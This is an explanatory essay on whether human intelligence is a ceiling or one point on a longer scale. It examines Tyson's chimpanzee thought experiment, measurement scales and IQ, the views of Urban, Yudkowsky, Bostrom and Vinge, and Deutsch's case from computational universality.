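# Is Human Intelligence a Ceiling or a Point on a Scale? The Argument About Minds "One Percent Beyond Us"

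## The question, and three things "ceiling" can mean

Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist and the director of the Hayden Planetarium in New York, often repeats a thought experiment about intelligence. In a September 2019 episode of *Cosmic Queries*, the question-and-answer edition of his radio show StarTalk, he said that about 1 percent of DNA separates humans from chimpanzees, and that the cleverest laboratory chimpanzees can do roughly what a human toddler can. He concluded that a species 1 percent further along "in that same vector of intelligence" would class Stephen Hawking with its own toddlers. Tyson returns to the idea in *Take Me to Your Leader* (2026), using 2 percent instead of 1, according to SuperSummary's reader's guide to the book.

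Does the conclusion follow? This is part of a wider question about whether human intelligence is at or near the top of what is possible or is one point on a scale that continues well above it. Philosophers, biologists and psychologists have all contributed to the debate. They have no example of Tyson's species to study, so much of the argument rests on the comparison with chimpanzees, on what biologists know about the demands brains place on the body, and on theories of what a mind can do in principle. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "ceiling" for quite different claims.

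### Three ceilings

A ceiling here is a limit that no amount of time, teaching or effort can overcome. A Wait But Why blog post, *Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?*, illustrates the idea with a group of chimpanzees that live for a million years and spend all of it with the best human teachers, who try to get them to the point of building a particle accelerator on their own. The post concludes that they would never get there. Only what *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) calls a hard limit, one that stops inquiry altogether, is a ceiling in this sense. Under a soft limit, each advance takes more resources than the last, so progress slows but doesn't stop.

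Someone who says that intelligence has a ceiling may mean any of these:

- **A ceiling on humans:** there are things that no human can ever understand.
- **A ceiling on evolved brains:** evolution cannot produce brains much better than the human one.
- **A ceiling on every possible mind:** no mind, evolved or built, could be of a higher kind than the human.

The astronomer Martin Rees means the ceiling on humans when he warns, in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, that humans may be as unaware of some concepts crucial to physics as a monkey is of Darwinism. Philosophers call this condition cognitive closure, a term from Colin McGinn. He defines a mind as closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to understand that theory. It matters a great deal whether "a human" means a brain alone or a brain with its notebooks, instruments and colleagues. Boudry and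 colleagues point out that nobody can see X-rays, but X-ray film turns them into something people can see, and mathematics and computers help thought in a similar way. A ceiling on humans is worth arguing about only if it would remain even with all such aids, in any combination.

Arguments for a ceiling on evolved brains usually start from how much energy brains use. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, notes that brains use more energy for their weight than almost any other organ, and that high abstract intelligence has been exceedingly rare in the history of life. He favors the explanation that for most animals its disadvantages outweigh its benefits. This is a reason to expect natural selection to stop increasing intelligence early, but it does not show that selection has to stop. Extrapolating the long-term trend, Wolpert expects future organisms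 with levels of intelligence that no living species has.

The claim that there is a ceiling on every possible mind depends on the distinction between differences of degree and differences of kind. Two minds differ in degree when one has more of an ability they share, as when one person can hold nine items in mind at once and most people can hold about seven. They differ in kind when one has an ability the other lacks altogether, as people who play chess seem to differ from pigs. Wolpert distinguishes the two, forecasting both higher levels of intelligence and new kinds of cognitive capability. A ceiling on every possible mind rules out only new kinds, so other minds could still be faster than ours, remember more or exist in greater numbers. The best-known defender of such a ceiling is the physicist David Deutsch. Wait But Why summarizes his position as the belief that once a species can compute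 in the full sense, a teacher could eventually explain anything to it.

Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. If Tyson is right, humans have a ceiling that his aliens do not share, and if those aliens evolved, it is not a ceiling for evolved brains in general.

Suppose that energy costs have permanently stopped natural selection at about the human level, and that engineers build a mind that can picture four-dimensional shapes as easily as people picture a cube. Evolved brains would then have a ceiling near the human level, but possible minds would not. Human understanding might not have a ceiling either, in the sense of facts that people could never learn. Mathematicians already work out the faces, edges and symmetries of the tesseract (the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube) without being able to picture it, and they might work out everything else the machine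 knows in the same slow way.

Finally, suppose that Deutsch is right and that selection could still make brains faster and give them more capacity. Then no possible mind is of a higher kind than ours, but humans can in principle understand anything intelligible, and our brains are not the best that evolution can produce.

The tesseract case depends on counting the power to picture a thing as a separate ability. If "of a higher kind" simply means "able to understand what humans never could", then anyone who denies that humans have a ceiling must also deny that a higher kind of mind is possible. But humans could have a ceiling even if no higher kind of mind were possible. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher whom Boudry and colleagues discuss, held that every finite cognitive system, evolved or not, has a built-in structure that puts some thoughts out of its reach. On his view every finite mind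 has a ceiling, and his argument is compatible with all of those ceilings being at about the same level. So discovering something that humans cannot understand would not by itself prove that any other mind could understand it.

*At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), an essay on the limits of physics, touches on all three claims in a few lines. It treats the human brain as a possible limit on knowledge, suggests that evolution or design might lift that limit, and says it is far from clear whether the improvement could go on for ever.

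### Intelligence, doing and understanding

Intelligence has no agreed definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy, including a statement signed by 52 experts that lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and learning from experience. The debate about ceilings uses the word in roughly that sense, to mean the ability to learn, solve problems and understand across many domains. The phrase "across many domains" excludes the migrating bird, which navigates superbly but does little else of the sort.

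Legg and Hutter's own, shorter definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This type of definition measures what an agent can do, and it includes understanding only by implication, as one of the things that help an agent succeed. Their fuller treatment, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), describes the definition as success-oriented and adds that intelligence might also arise from capacities that humans do not have.

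Doing and understanding often go together, but either can occur without the other. A student may follow every step of a proof that she could never have found. Physicists predict the results of quantum experiments with extreme accuracy and still find the quantum world hard to make sense of. Boudry and colleagues would say that the physicists have representational access, which is an accurate theory of some part of the world, but lack imaginative understanding, which is an immediate, intuitive grasp of what the theory says. They object that McGinn infers a lack of the first from a lack of the second. He argues that the correct theory of how a brain gives rise to a mind is inaccessible because people's heads spin when they think about the question. But heads also spin over the quantum world, and physicists have an accurate theory of it.

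Tyson's thought experiment makes a similar shift from ability to understanding. It first supposes that an alien toddler can do the calculations Hawking does in his head. It then claims that ordinary aliens would have thoughts beyond the best human capacity to understand, which does not follow from the toddler's arithmetic. Wait But Why at least makes the two claims separately, saying that a chimpanzee cannot build a skyscraper and also cannot grasp that anyone built one. A species might be able to do more than humans can without being so completely beyond their understanding.

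### What "one percent more" requires

"One percent beyond us" is a statement about quantity, so whether it means anything depends on the type of scale. The standard classification of scales goes back to a 1946 article in *Science* by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, summarised in Penn State's *Attribute Measurement Scales*. Stevens described four types. The nominal scale only labels things, like the numbers on players' shirts, but the other three are relevant to Tyson's percentage.

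An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. In a race, the winner may beat the runner-up by a hundredth of a second and the runner-up may beat the third by a minute, though the places are one apart in both cases. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Levels of Measurement* gives the example of American states ranked by population, where California leads Texas by 12 million people and Texas leads Florida by 7 million.

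An interval scale has equal steps. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as big as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because zero is just the point at which water freezes. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, and 68 is not twice 50.

A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, where there is none of the thing being measured. Weight in kilograms is an example. Something 1 percent heavier than a kilogram weighs 1.01 kilograms, and it is still 1 percent heavier if both weights are given in pounds. This is the only one of the three scales on which "1 percent more" has a meaning.

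The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's scale types to guide the design of statistical software. Their objection does not make percentages meaningful on a scale without a true zero.

### IQ and the general factor

IQ is the obvious candidate for a scale of intelligence, and it is essentially a rank. The name, intelligence quotient, comes from an older method. In 1912 William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age. The Stanford-Binet test, which Lewis Terman published in 1916, expressed the result as a percentage, so an eight-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old scored 125. Modern test makers instead give the test to a large sample, rank each result against that sample, and convert the rank to a point on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard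 deviation (the usual measure of spread around the mean) of 15. About two-thirds of people then score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130.

An IQ score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98 in 100 comparable people. As the psychologist Richard Haier insists, it does not make that person 30 percent smarter than someone who scores 100. He adds that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136 (Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*). Specialists do not quite agree on what kind of scale IQ is. Haier calls it an interval scale that only estimates a rank order. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* calls it ordinal "at best", and the table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists standard scores, which include IQ scores, under interval scales with a question mark. None of these sources treats IQ as a ratio scale.

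An IQ of zero would be nearly seven standard deviations below the average, not an absence of intelligence. At the top, the highest score a bell curve predicts among eight billion people is about 195, because only one of them should score that far above the mean. That limit reflects the number of people alive and doesn't measure what a brain can do. Neither a chimpanzee nor Tyson's alien would have a place on the curve, because the comparison group contains only humans.

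Haier wrote in 2014 that nobody had a ratio scale of intelligence, though he thought reaction times in milliseconds might lead to one. More recently, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* rates tasks instead of minds, by how much they demand of an AI system. Its scales start at zero, for no demand, and a task at level 6 is meant to demand twice as much as one at level 3. Such scales might in time give "twice as hard" a meaning for tasks, but getting from there to "1 percent more intelligent than a human" would take a further argument.

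IQ rests on a finding that does not depend on the choice of zero. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic or puzzles with shapes. The general factor, or *g*, is a statistical summary of this shared tendency. IQ tests estimate *g*, some better than others, but Haier warns against treating a score as *g* itself. *General intelligence* (2018), a post on the blog The Panda's Thumb, compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which is real but combines lung capacity, muscle strength and much else, and is not located in any one part of the body.

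The general factor, *g*, describes how people differ from one another. An ability that all people had in equal measure could not show up in it, however important, because it would produce no differences between them. So *g* could be real and still miss whatever separates humans from chimpanzees.

### Four views

One view is that humans are a point on a long scale of intelligence, and that minds above us could see us as we see chimpanzees. Deutsch and those who agree with him hold that a mind could be faster or have more memory than a human mind, but could not be of a higher kind. McGinn, Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky hold that the human mind has its own ceiling, whatever may be true of other minds. The fourth view is that there is no single scale, because intelligence is a collection of abilities that need not rise and fall together.

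These four answers address different questions, so they are not rivals. For instance, Wait But Why pictures intelligence as a staircase with humans somewhere in the middle, and infers from this that humans must have a ceiling too.

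## The view that humans are one point on a long scale

Tim Urban, who writes Wait But Why, places humans partway up the scale of intelligence. Tyson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge have all argued for something similar. Each takes an animal that we clearly outclass and asks readers to picture a mind that outclasses us in the same way. Tyson's version has the most explicit steps.

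### Tyson's argument, step by step

As Tyson gave it on StarTalk, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. About 1 percent of DNA differs between humans and chimpanzees.
2. The difference in brain power may be as small as that figure.
3. The smartest chimpanzees in laboratories can do what human toddlers do. They stack boxes to reach a banana, put up an umbrella and use rudimentary sign language.
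4. Suppose that a species lies 1 percent beyond humans in the same direction.
5. Then the smartest human can do what that species' toddlers do, and its average adults have thoughts that no human can understand.

Tyson is right to be cautious and say "maybe" at the second step, because the 1 percent that geneticists count is not a difference in brain power. A small difference in a set of instructions can make a large difference to the result. For example, deleting one line from a thousand-line program can stop it from running at all.

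The second step also fits badly with the fifth. If the gap between humans and chimpanzees is small, it is odd that an equally small gap should put the aliens' everyday conversation permanently out of our reach. Tyson seems to answer that the gap looks small only to a far more advanced species. He suggests that such a species may not see much difference between pulling termites out of a mound with a well-chosen stick and building the Hubble telescope. This makes the two steps consistent, but it assumes that the scale extends far above us, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

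The argument depends very little on the percentage. The figure does not appear in Tyson's essay *The Cosmic Perspective*, which ran in Natural History in April 2007. Tyson writes only that chimpanzees differ from us genetically in "trifling ways", and asks readers to imagine a life-form "whose brainpower is to ours as ours is to a chimpanzee's". Its toddlers learn multivariable calculus, and its schoolchildren bring home our most complex theorems for their parents to put on the refrigerator.

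Retellings of the argument added the percentages. A video of Tyson making the argument was circulating by 2012, when *Neil deGrasse Tyson and his Lovecraftian "Disturbing Thought"*, in The Lovecraft eZine, gave the difference as less than 2 percent. Tyson said 1 percent on StarTalk in 2019 and returned to 2 percent in his 2026 book. The aliens are the same in every version, because they are as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, whatever percentage is given for that gap. The number matters only when people raise or lower it to imagine different aliens. The Lovecraft eZine article describes aliens 5, 10 and 50 percent more "improved" than us, who would think less of us than we do of ants. Those figures would require a ratio scale of intelligence, which nobody has.

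The 2007 version is better because it requires no measurement. But it begins with the word "imagine", and imagining such a life-form doesn't show whether one is possible.

A separate problem with the toddler comparison is that matching a toddler's performance says little about what a creature can come to understand. A clever chimpanzee and a human toddler may perform equally well now, but the toddler will go on to learn long division and the chimpanzee, as Tyson writes, never will. Hawking might match an alien toddler because he had reached a limit, or because he had never been taught what older aliens learn. Tyson's claim that we could never follow the aliens rests on a different example. He says that if you tell a chimpanzee you will meet it at Starbucks for coffee tomorrow at 8:30, nothing in the sentence makes sense to it or ever will. This illustrates a ceiling much better, but it applies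 to us only if our position relative to the aliens is like the chimpanzee's relative to us in that respect.

Tyson allows humans "one out", which concedes more than his tone suggests. Our knowledge is cumulative, so each generation builds on what earlier ones learned, and nobody today has to invent calculus again.

No single brain produced the Hubble telescope, so comparing it with a termite stick means comparing the work of many generations with something one animal can do in an afternoon. Part of the gap therefore comes from inherited knowledge rather than brain power. A species that accumulates knowledge can also come to understand more than any one member could work out alone, perhaps enough to follow the aliens. But more generations will not help with an idea that does not break down into steps some human can manage, and Tyson says he lies awake wondering whether the universe contains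 complexities of that sort.

### Urban's staircase

Urban's staircase has a species on each step. In Wait But Why, he says that a species two steps above us would be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. We could no more understand what it made than a chimpanzee can understand a skyscraper, even if it tried to explain. An earlier essay on AI, Wait But Why (2015), puts a machine on that step and calls it only slightly superintelligent. A machine near the top of the staircase would be as far above us as we are above ants. In a talk covered by Knowledge at Wharton, Urban also relied on the small difference in DNA between humans and chimpanzees.

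His main reason for thinking that humans have a ceiling is how similar we are to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees would fail even after the million years of teaching he imagines, and he finds it hard to believe that one species came to have no ceiling at all in the last few million years. He admits that his intuitions conflict. It also seems right to him that a very smart human, given a million years and a team of superintelligent teachers, would eventually grasp anything, but the comparison with chimpanzees makes him doubt this.

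In the 2015 essay, Urban argues that the chimpanzees would fail because their brains lack the modules for complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning that human brains have. If he is right, humans have a similar ceiling only if our brains are also missing modules, and the similarity of the two species doesn't establish whether they are.

An alphabet shows why. You cannot spell every English word with only 20 of the 26 letters, but you can with all 26, and a 27th would add nothing. Someone who had watched the alphabet grow from 15 letters to 20 to 26 might reasonably expect a longer one to let us spell more words, but they would be wrong. Deutsch thinks the human mind is complete in something like this way. Urban could fairly reply that nobody has shown it to be complete, but that would leave the question open. His staircase does not answer it, because he could observe the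 steps below us but drew the ones above by continuing the pattern.

He also overstates how helpless we would be. According to the 2015 essay, a machine near the top of the staircase could spend years trying to teach us the simplest inkling of what it knows, and fail. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) considers a far larger mind, a Matrioshka brain, a computer built around a star to use its energy. Physics limits how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime. The speed of light sets a minimum delay on messages between several such brains, and game theory gives some idea of how the processes inside one would compete for resources. Knowing these limits is much less than following the mind's thoughts, but no chimpanzee can work out the energy budget of a city, so we would not be quite as helpless as the chimpanzee is.

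### Yudkowsky's line

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that most people picture a scale of intelligence with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. His own scale starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein close together just beyond them, and continues far past Einstein. He justifies the spacing by brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by what he calls "engine tweaks". He says both are much further from a chimpanzee than from each other.

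The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to culture. He had grown up on science fiction about computers the size of planets, and compared with those, Einstein does not look like the top of the scale. He admits in the same essay that arguing from fiction is a fallacy.

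When the essay first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, one commenter thought Yudkowsky had undersold his point, since a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But this is at least as good an objection to his argument, because if a list of shared brain parts puts a mouse next to Einstein, the list is a poor guide to intelligence. Another commenter accepted the order of the points but asked what the scale was. Einstein might be 20 percent smarter than the commenter, or three times, or ten times, depending on the scale. A third proposed the sentience quotient, a logarithmic measure on which humans score about 13 and the maximum is about 50. Someone replied that it measures how efficiently a thing processes information, and that a Josephson junction, a superconducting electronic component, scores around 23 without being very smart.

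Anna Salamon, another commenter, wrote that the line might measure either how much design effort it takes to build a mind or what the mind can accomplish. She thought the distance between chimpanzees and humans was obviously much larger than any distance between humans in design effort, because the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve, but that this was less obvious for accomplishment. Yudkowsky called this a fair point, though he doubted that the two scales would diverge as much as the commenters thought. He added that he was interested in whatever produces the accomplishments. If one of two identical Einsteins spent his life in an asylum, the historical record would make the other look far more intelligent.

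Given Salamon's distinction, Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may both be right. Einstein could be close to the village idiot in design but far from him in ability. That would help Tyson's case a little, because it would mean that modest changes to a brain can have large results. It would not show that changes beyond Einstein would continue to have large results.

Yudkowsky has some evidence that doesn't depend on the drawing. Human brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over how to share the meat, and he thinks it remarkable that Einstein could use one to do physics. Most people need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. One commenter objected that some people do it easily and that others learn tricks, but a pocket calculator beats nearly all of them. The human brain is therefore far from the best possible device for arithmetic. It is harder to say whether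 the same is true of understanding, since calculators work faster than we do without understanding anything.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge distinguishes speed from other mental advantages. He calls a mind "weakly superhuman" if it is like ours but runs much faster, perhaps a million times. Strong superhumanity would be something more, though he finds it hard to say precisely what. He asks whether a dog with a greatly speeded-up mind would have a single human-like insight in a thousand years of a dog's life. He adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

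Most people will answer no, and if they are right, no amount of speed makes up for what is missing in at least one kind of mind. We feel sure about the dog because we have the insights it would never reach. The test is much harder to apply to ourselves, because nobody has a list of insights that humans lack against which to check a sped-up human.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has three categories where Vinge has two. Katja Grace summarizes them in *Superintelligence 5*, her reading guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do, and it need not be faster or better at the rest.

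To explain quality, Bostrom compares humans with other animals, and also compares people who have a certain cognitive ability with people who lack it. 

The second comparison is more telling because everyone in it is human. If someone who is otherwise as quick as anyone else can be unable to do a whole kind of task because they lack one ability, there may be other abilities that all humans lack without noticing.

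Bostrom also distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first building a different mind. Any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, so all three can indirectly do the same things. By the same reasoning, ordinary humans might one day build a quality superintelligence, though they would not necessarily understand what it understood.

Tyson has in mind an advantage in quality, and nobody knows what 1 percent of that would be. Grace remarks that it is not obvious how to multiply quality by a particular factor. Speed and numbers both have a true zero, so "1 percent faster" means something, but a person who did an hour's thinking in 59 minutes and 24 seconds would not seem to have a higher kind of mind.

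### First past the threshold

One of Bostrom's arguments doesn't depend on comparing humans with animals. In a passage from the book, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*, he says that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He says we fill that niche because we got there first, not because we are especially well suited to it.

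The reasoning appears to be that if starting a civilization takes some minimum of intelligence, and evolution raises intelligence in small steps, then the first species to reach the minimum will have only just reached it. That species will build cities and telescopes long before evolution can make it much cleverer, so its members will still be just above the minimum when they ask how intelligent they are. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about AI, adds that the human level is accidental and not a natural plateau, because it depends on such things as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can fit through the birth canal.

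The first species on any planet to ask whether its intelligence is a ceiling will probably be the most intelligent one there, however far the scale continues. So the fact that humans are the most intelligent species we know of doesn't show that there isn't much above us. Bostrom makes a related point in an essay for Edge, that human brain power, unlike the speed of light, is not eternally fixed.

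Tyson reached a similarly modest view of humanity by another route in 2001, before he was using chimpanzees to make the point. In his written testimony to Congress, *The Search for Life in the Universe* (Tyson, 2001), he appealed to the Copernican principle, the working assumption that there is nothing special about our place in the universe. He noted that humans had understood radio waves for less than a century and might rank as primitive among technological species. He was more careful about intelligence. Because people still disagree about how to define and measure it in humans, he wondered what it even means to ask about the intelligence of extraterrestrials. He also warned that no step is riskier for a scientist than generalizing from a single example.

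A species that has been developing technology for longer than we have need not be more intelligent. *What should you do if you meet an alien?* (Spry, 2026) reprints the prologue to Tyson's 2026 book, in which he concludes that any aliens who reach Earth from outside the solar system must be more advanced than us "in every way". They would certainly have better spacecraft. But if knowledge accumulates, as Tyson says ours does, they might simply have had longer to accumulate it.

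The threshold argument assumes that intelligence rose in small steps and that a lack of intelligence was what held civilization back. Either assumption could be wrong. If one late change made a large difference, it could have carried our ancestors well past the minimum intelligence needed for civilization at once. And *Homo sapiens* existed for well over 100,000 years before anyone built a city. People may have been barely clever enough and slow to get started, as Bostrom's remark would suggest, or they may have been easily clever enough but lacked the right climate, numbers or inherited knowledge. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on AI, points out that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes have all arrived at similar limits of intelligence, and asks whether humans have gone past them. If humans were first to cross a threshold in passing on knowledge instead, being first is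 little evidence of how individual human brains compare with the minimum.

Even if both assumptions hold, the argument shows only that we are near the bottom of the range of species that can start a civilization, not how long that range is. When Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, in 1954, he beat the mark by 0.6 seconds. By 1999 the record was 3 minutes 43 seconds, about 7 percent faster. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in 1903, covered 120 feet, and by the late 1970s airliners were crossing the Atlantic faster than sound. Bannister and the Wrights had both just passed a threshold, and nobody could have worked out from that fact alone which of them had more room for improvement. Estimating how far intelligence can go requires knowing what limits brains and what limits thinking, just as predicting progress in running and flight requires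 knowing about muscles and engines.

### The case without a single scale

Tyson's vector, Urban's staircase and Yudkowsky's line all measure intelligence along one dimension. Ian Mullen found the idea fascinating, but in StarTalk's *Neil Tyson Explores the World of Primates* (2017) he wondered whether the difference in DNA might instead create different categories of intelligence, like apples and oranges.

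Yudkowsky no longer relies on a single dimension either. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would be lethal to humanity. In the book's online supplement, *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* answers no. They write that more computing hardware will not always produce a smarter machine, that greater intelligence will not always bring greater power, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they argue that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, that there is still "a clear and qualitative gap between us and the chimpanzees", and that a similar gap could open between machines and us.

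This claim is weaker than the line of 2008 and easier to defend. It requires no units and no agreement about where Einstein goes. The claim is only that one mind can outclass another across the board even when no single number measures both, and the comparison with chimpanzees shows that this can happen. A similar gap above humans remains only a possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares support it mainly by shifting the burden of proof. They accept that complications and limits exist, but ask why these would happen to stop a machine close to the human range, when biological brains have limitations that machines don't share.

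That question works well against anyone who thinks that limits on speed, memory or energy stop all minds at about our level, because that would be a strange coincidence. It has much less force against Deutsch. He thinks the important line is between minds that can explain anything and minds that cannot, and that any species able to discuss the question has already crossed it.

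## The view that no mind could be of a higher kind than the human

David Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, thinks that all minds capable of explaining things are alike in the same way that computers are. A phone and a supercomputer differ enormously in speed and memory, but given enough time and storage, either can do any calculation that the other can.

### How one machine can imitate another

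In 1936 Alan Turing described a very simple kind of computer. It has a long paper tape divided into squares, some blank and some with a symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

One such machine adds 1 to a binary number. It starts at the rightmost digit. If the square holds a 1, the machine changes it to 0 and moves one square left. If the square holds a 0 or is blank, the machine writes a 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, leaving 1100 (twelve).

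Anyone can do the same with a pencil by following the same rules, and Turing realized that another machine could too. One part of the second machine's tape would hold the adding machine's rules, and another part would hold a copy of the adding machine's tape, with a mark for the position of the head and a note of the current state. The second machine finds the rule that applies, changes the symbol, moves the mark, updates the note and starts again. Its own rules are only for looking up and following other rules, so they never have to change. A machine that can do this with any table of rules is a universal machine. Computational universality is why the same laptop can run a word processor and a chess program.

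Turing's design is one way of defining computation. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, write that the many others proposed in the decades since have all proved equivalent to his. The Church-Turing thesis generalizes from this, holding that a Turing machine can compute anything computable. Nobody can prove the thesis, because it is partly a definition of "computable", but nobody has found a counterexample.

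The universal machine is slower than the machine it imitates because it has to search the rules and update its notes for each step it imitates. It also needs memory for the other machine's rules and for everything that machine has stored. Šekrst and Skansi point out that a computation can reuse memory but not time.

For most designs the delay is tolerable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that details such as the number of tapes almost never determine whether a computation is practical. Quantum computers, Deutsch's own field, may be an exception. A large one could quickly find the prime factors of very long numbers, which nobody knows how to do quickly on an ordinary computer. An ordinary computer would still find the same factors eventually, so two machines can have exactly the same abilities and differ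 hugely in how long they take.

### Deutsch's dilemma

Martin Rees speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch responds by asking what our brains would lack. If they lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He quotes Einstein as saying "My pencil and I are more clever than I", although he said in the 2025 episode *David Deutsch* of Sana's podcast that he doesn't know where the quotation comes from.

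But perhaps we lack a quality that no amount of speed or memory could replace. Deutsch thinks this claim amounts to saying that the world cannot be explained, and he compares it to an appeal to the supernatural. If we believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain, he sees no reason for having given up the myth of Persephone, the goddess whose yearly stay in the underworld was supposed to cause winter.

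Deutsch expands on the argument about hardware in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, which the Dwarkesh Podcast posted in January 2022. If mathematical insight, or love, depended on a special part of the brain, somebody born without that part could still have the ability. The part would affect the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would do the same job. If aliens have a special organ for concepts beyond quantum mechanics, we could in principle build that too.

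Deutsch's answer to the idea that we might lack a quality is weaker. If aliens can explain the world and humans can't, the world is still explicable. Rees would be denying that the world is explicable only if "explicable" meant "explicable by humans", and Deutsch would then be assuming what he set out to prove.

Deutsch's argument is stronger when he objects that such limits are arbitrary. Patel asked him what could show that some interesting problems are insoluble. Deutsch replied that his view is philosophical and no experiment could refute it, but that claims of insolubility are bad explanations because people can make them about anything. He could claim that a robot had replaced Patel a minute ago and was reciting a script, and no quick test would settle it. To believe that something is impossible, we need an explanation of why. Mathematicians have one for statements they can prove undecidable.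 Even then, Deutsch says, if a law of physics contained an undecidable function, we could write the function down and study its properties, though we could not calculate all its values.

This is a good reason not to declare a problem beyond us just because it is hard, but a weak reason to think that nothing is beyond us. A species that could argue but had a ceiling would also have no example of a concept it lacked and no account of why it lacked one. Deutsch would answer that any species able to argue about this has no ceiling, but that is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

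### From computing to explaining

Deutsch claims that human brains are universal computers and that people are universal explainers, able to create any explanation that can be created.

On Sana's podcast, he gave a short argument for the claim about computers. No model of computation is more powerful than a universal Turing machine. People can imitate a universal Turing machine by mental arithmetic, so they have at least that much power, and they cannot have more.

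The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose disputes the last step. Following the philosopher John Lucas, he argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a computer working by fixed formal rules can never establish that its own rules are consistent, whereas human mathematicians can. If so, brains do something that no computer does, and Deutsch could not use the theory of computers to limit what other minds might do. Aaronson objects that human mathematicians make mistakes about consistency, as Gottlob Frege did when he trusted a system that turned out to be inconsistent. If we allow a computer to make mistakes too, the theorem no longer shows that it differs from us.

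Even if brains are universal computers, it doesn't follow that people are universal explainers. Deutsch told Sana that a chess engine, a large language model and a human brain are all at the same level as hardware, but a chess engine explains nothing. He said the difference is in the program, and that nobody yet understands, even in principle, what kind of program makes something a general intelligence. His claim that people are universal explainers is therefore about a program that nobody can yet describe.

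His remarks about apes make the gap between the two claims even clearer. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a fully human mind, despite having much less memory, if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, though he thinks it would be highly immoral to try. On his account, an ape's brain may have the hardware needed to understand quantum theory, but no teacher could get the ape to understand it without those changes.

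We might be in the same position relative to Tyson's aliens. Our brains might be able to run the aliens' program if someone rewired them, even if no amount of study would let us learn it. A universal machine can run any program that someone loads into it, but a person has to learn the program, starting from what they already know.

Šekrst and Skansi propose a wider version of the Church-Turing thesis, under which a Turing machine can solve anything solvable. They consider the objection that someone may console a sad friend without following any procedure, and reply that getting it right by accident is not a solution, just as winning the lottery is not a sensible way to manage money. If they are right that every real solution involves a procedure, some program could do whatever the aliens do when they think, but a human might still be unable to learn it.

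Deutsch thinks that universality tends to arrive in a jump, which is why he thinks we don't have an ape's problem. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits and the rule that a digit's position gives its value are enough to write every whole number. That modest improvement removed the system's limit, and Deutsch thinks something similar happened to our ancestors' ability to explain.

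But a system can be universal for one purpose and limited for another. The ten digits can represent every whole number but not one half. Adding a decimal point lets them represent one half, but the square root of 2 still can't be written out in full. We know what each system leaves out because mathematicians can define numbers independently of how they are written. Nobody has a similar list of all possible explanations to compare with the ones people can create. In the book, Deutsch grants that there could be several levels of universality, and tentatively assumes that there is only one because he knows of no plausible argument for the others.

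Patel looked for a lower level of creativity in cats. A cat that wants to open a door may climb onto a countertop and jump at the handle, without having seen another cat do it. This looks like making a guess and testing it. If a cat can have a limited form of creativity, perhaps humans have a larger but still limited form. Deutsch replied that a cat's genes give it a program that can deal with branches the cat has never seen, and that the same program could deal with a door handle. A dog stuck in a bush, he said, can only shake itself, because it has no idea of making matters temporarily worse to get out. This is a plausible account of cats and dogs, but it doesn't show that a limited form of creativity is impossible.

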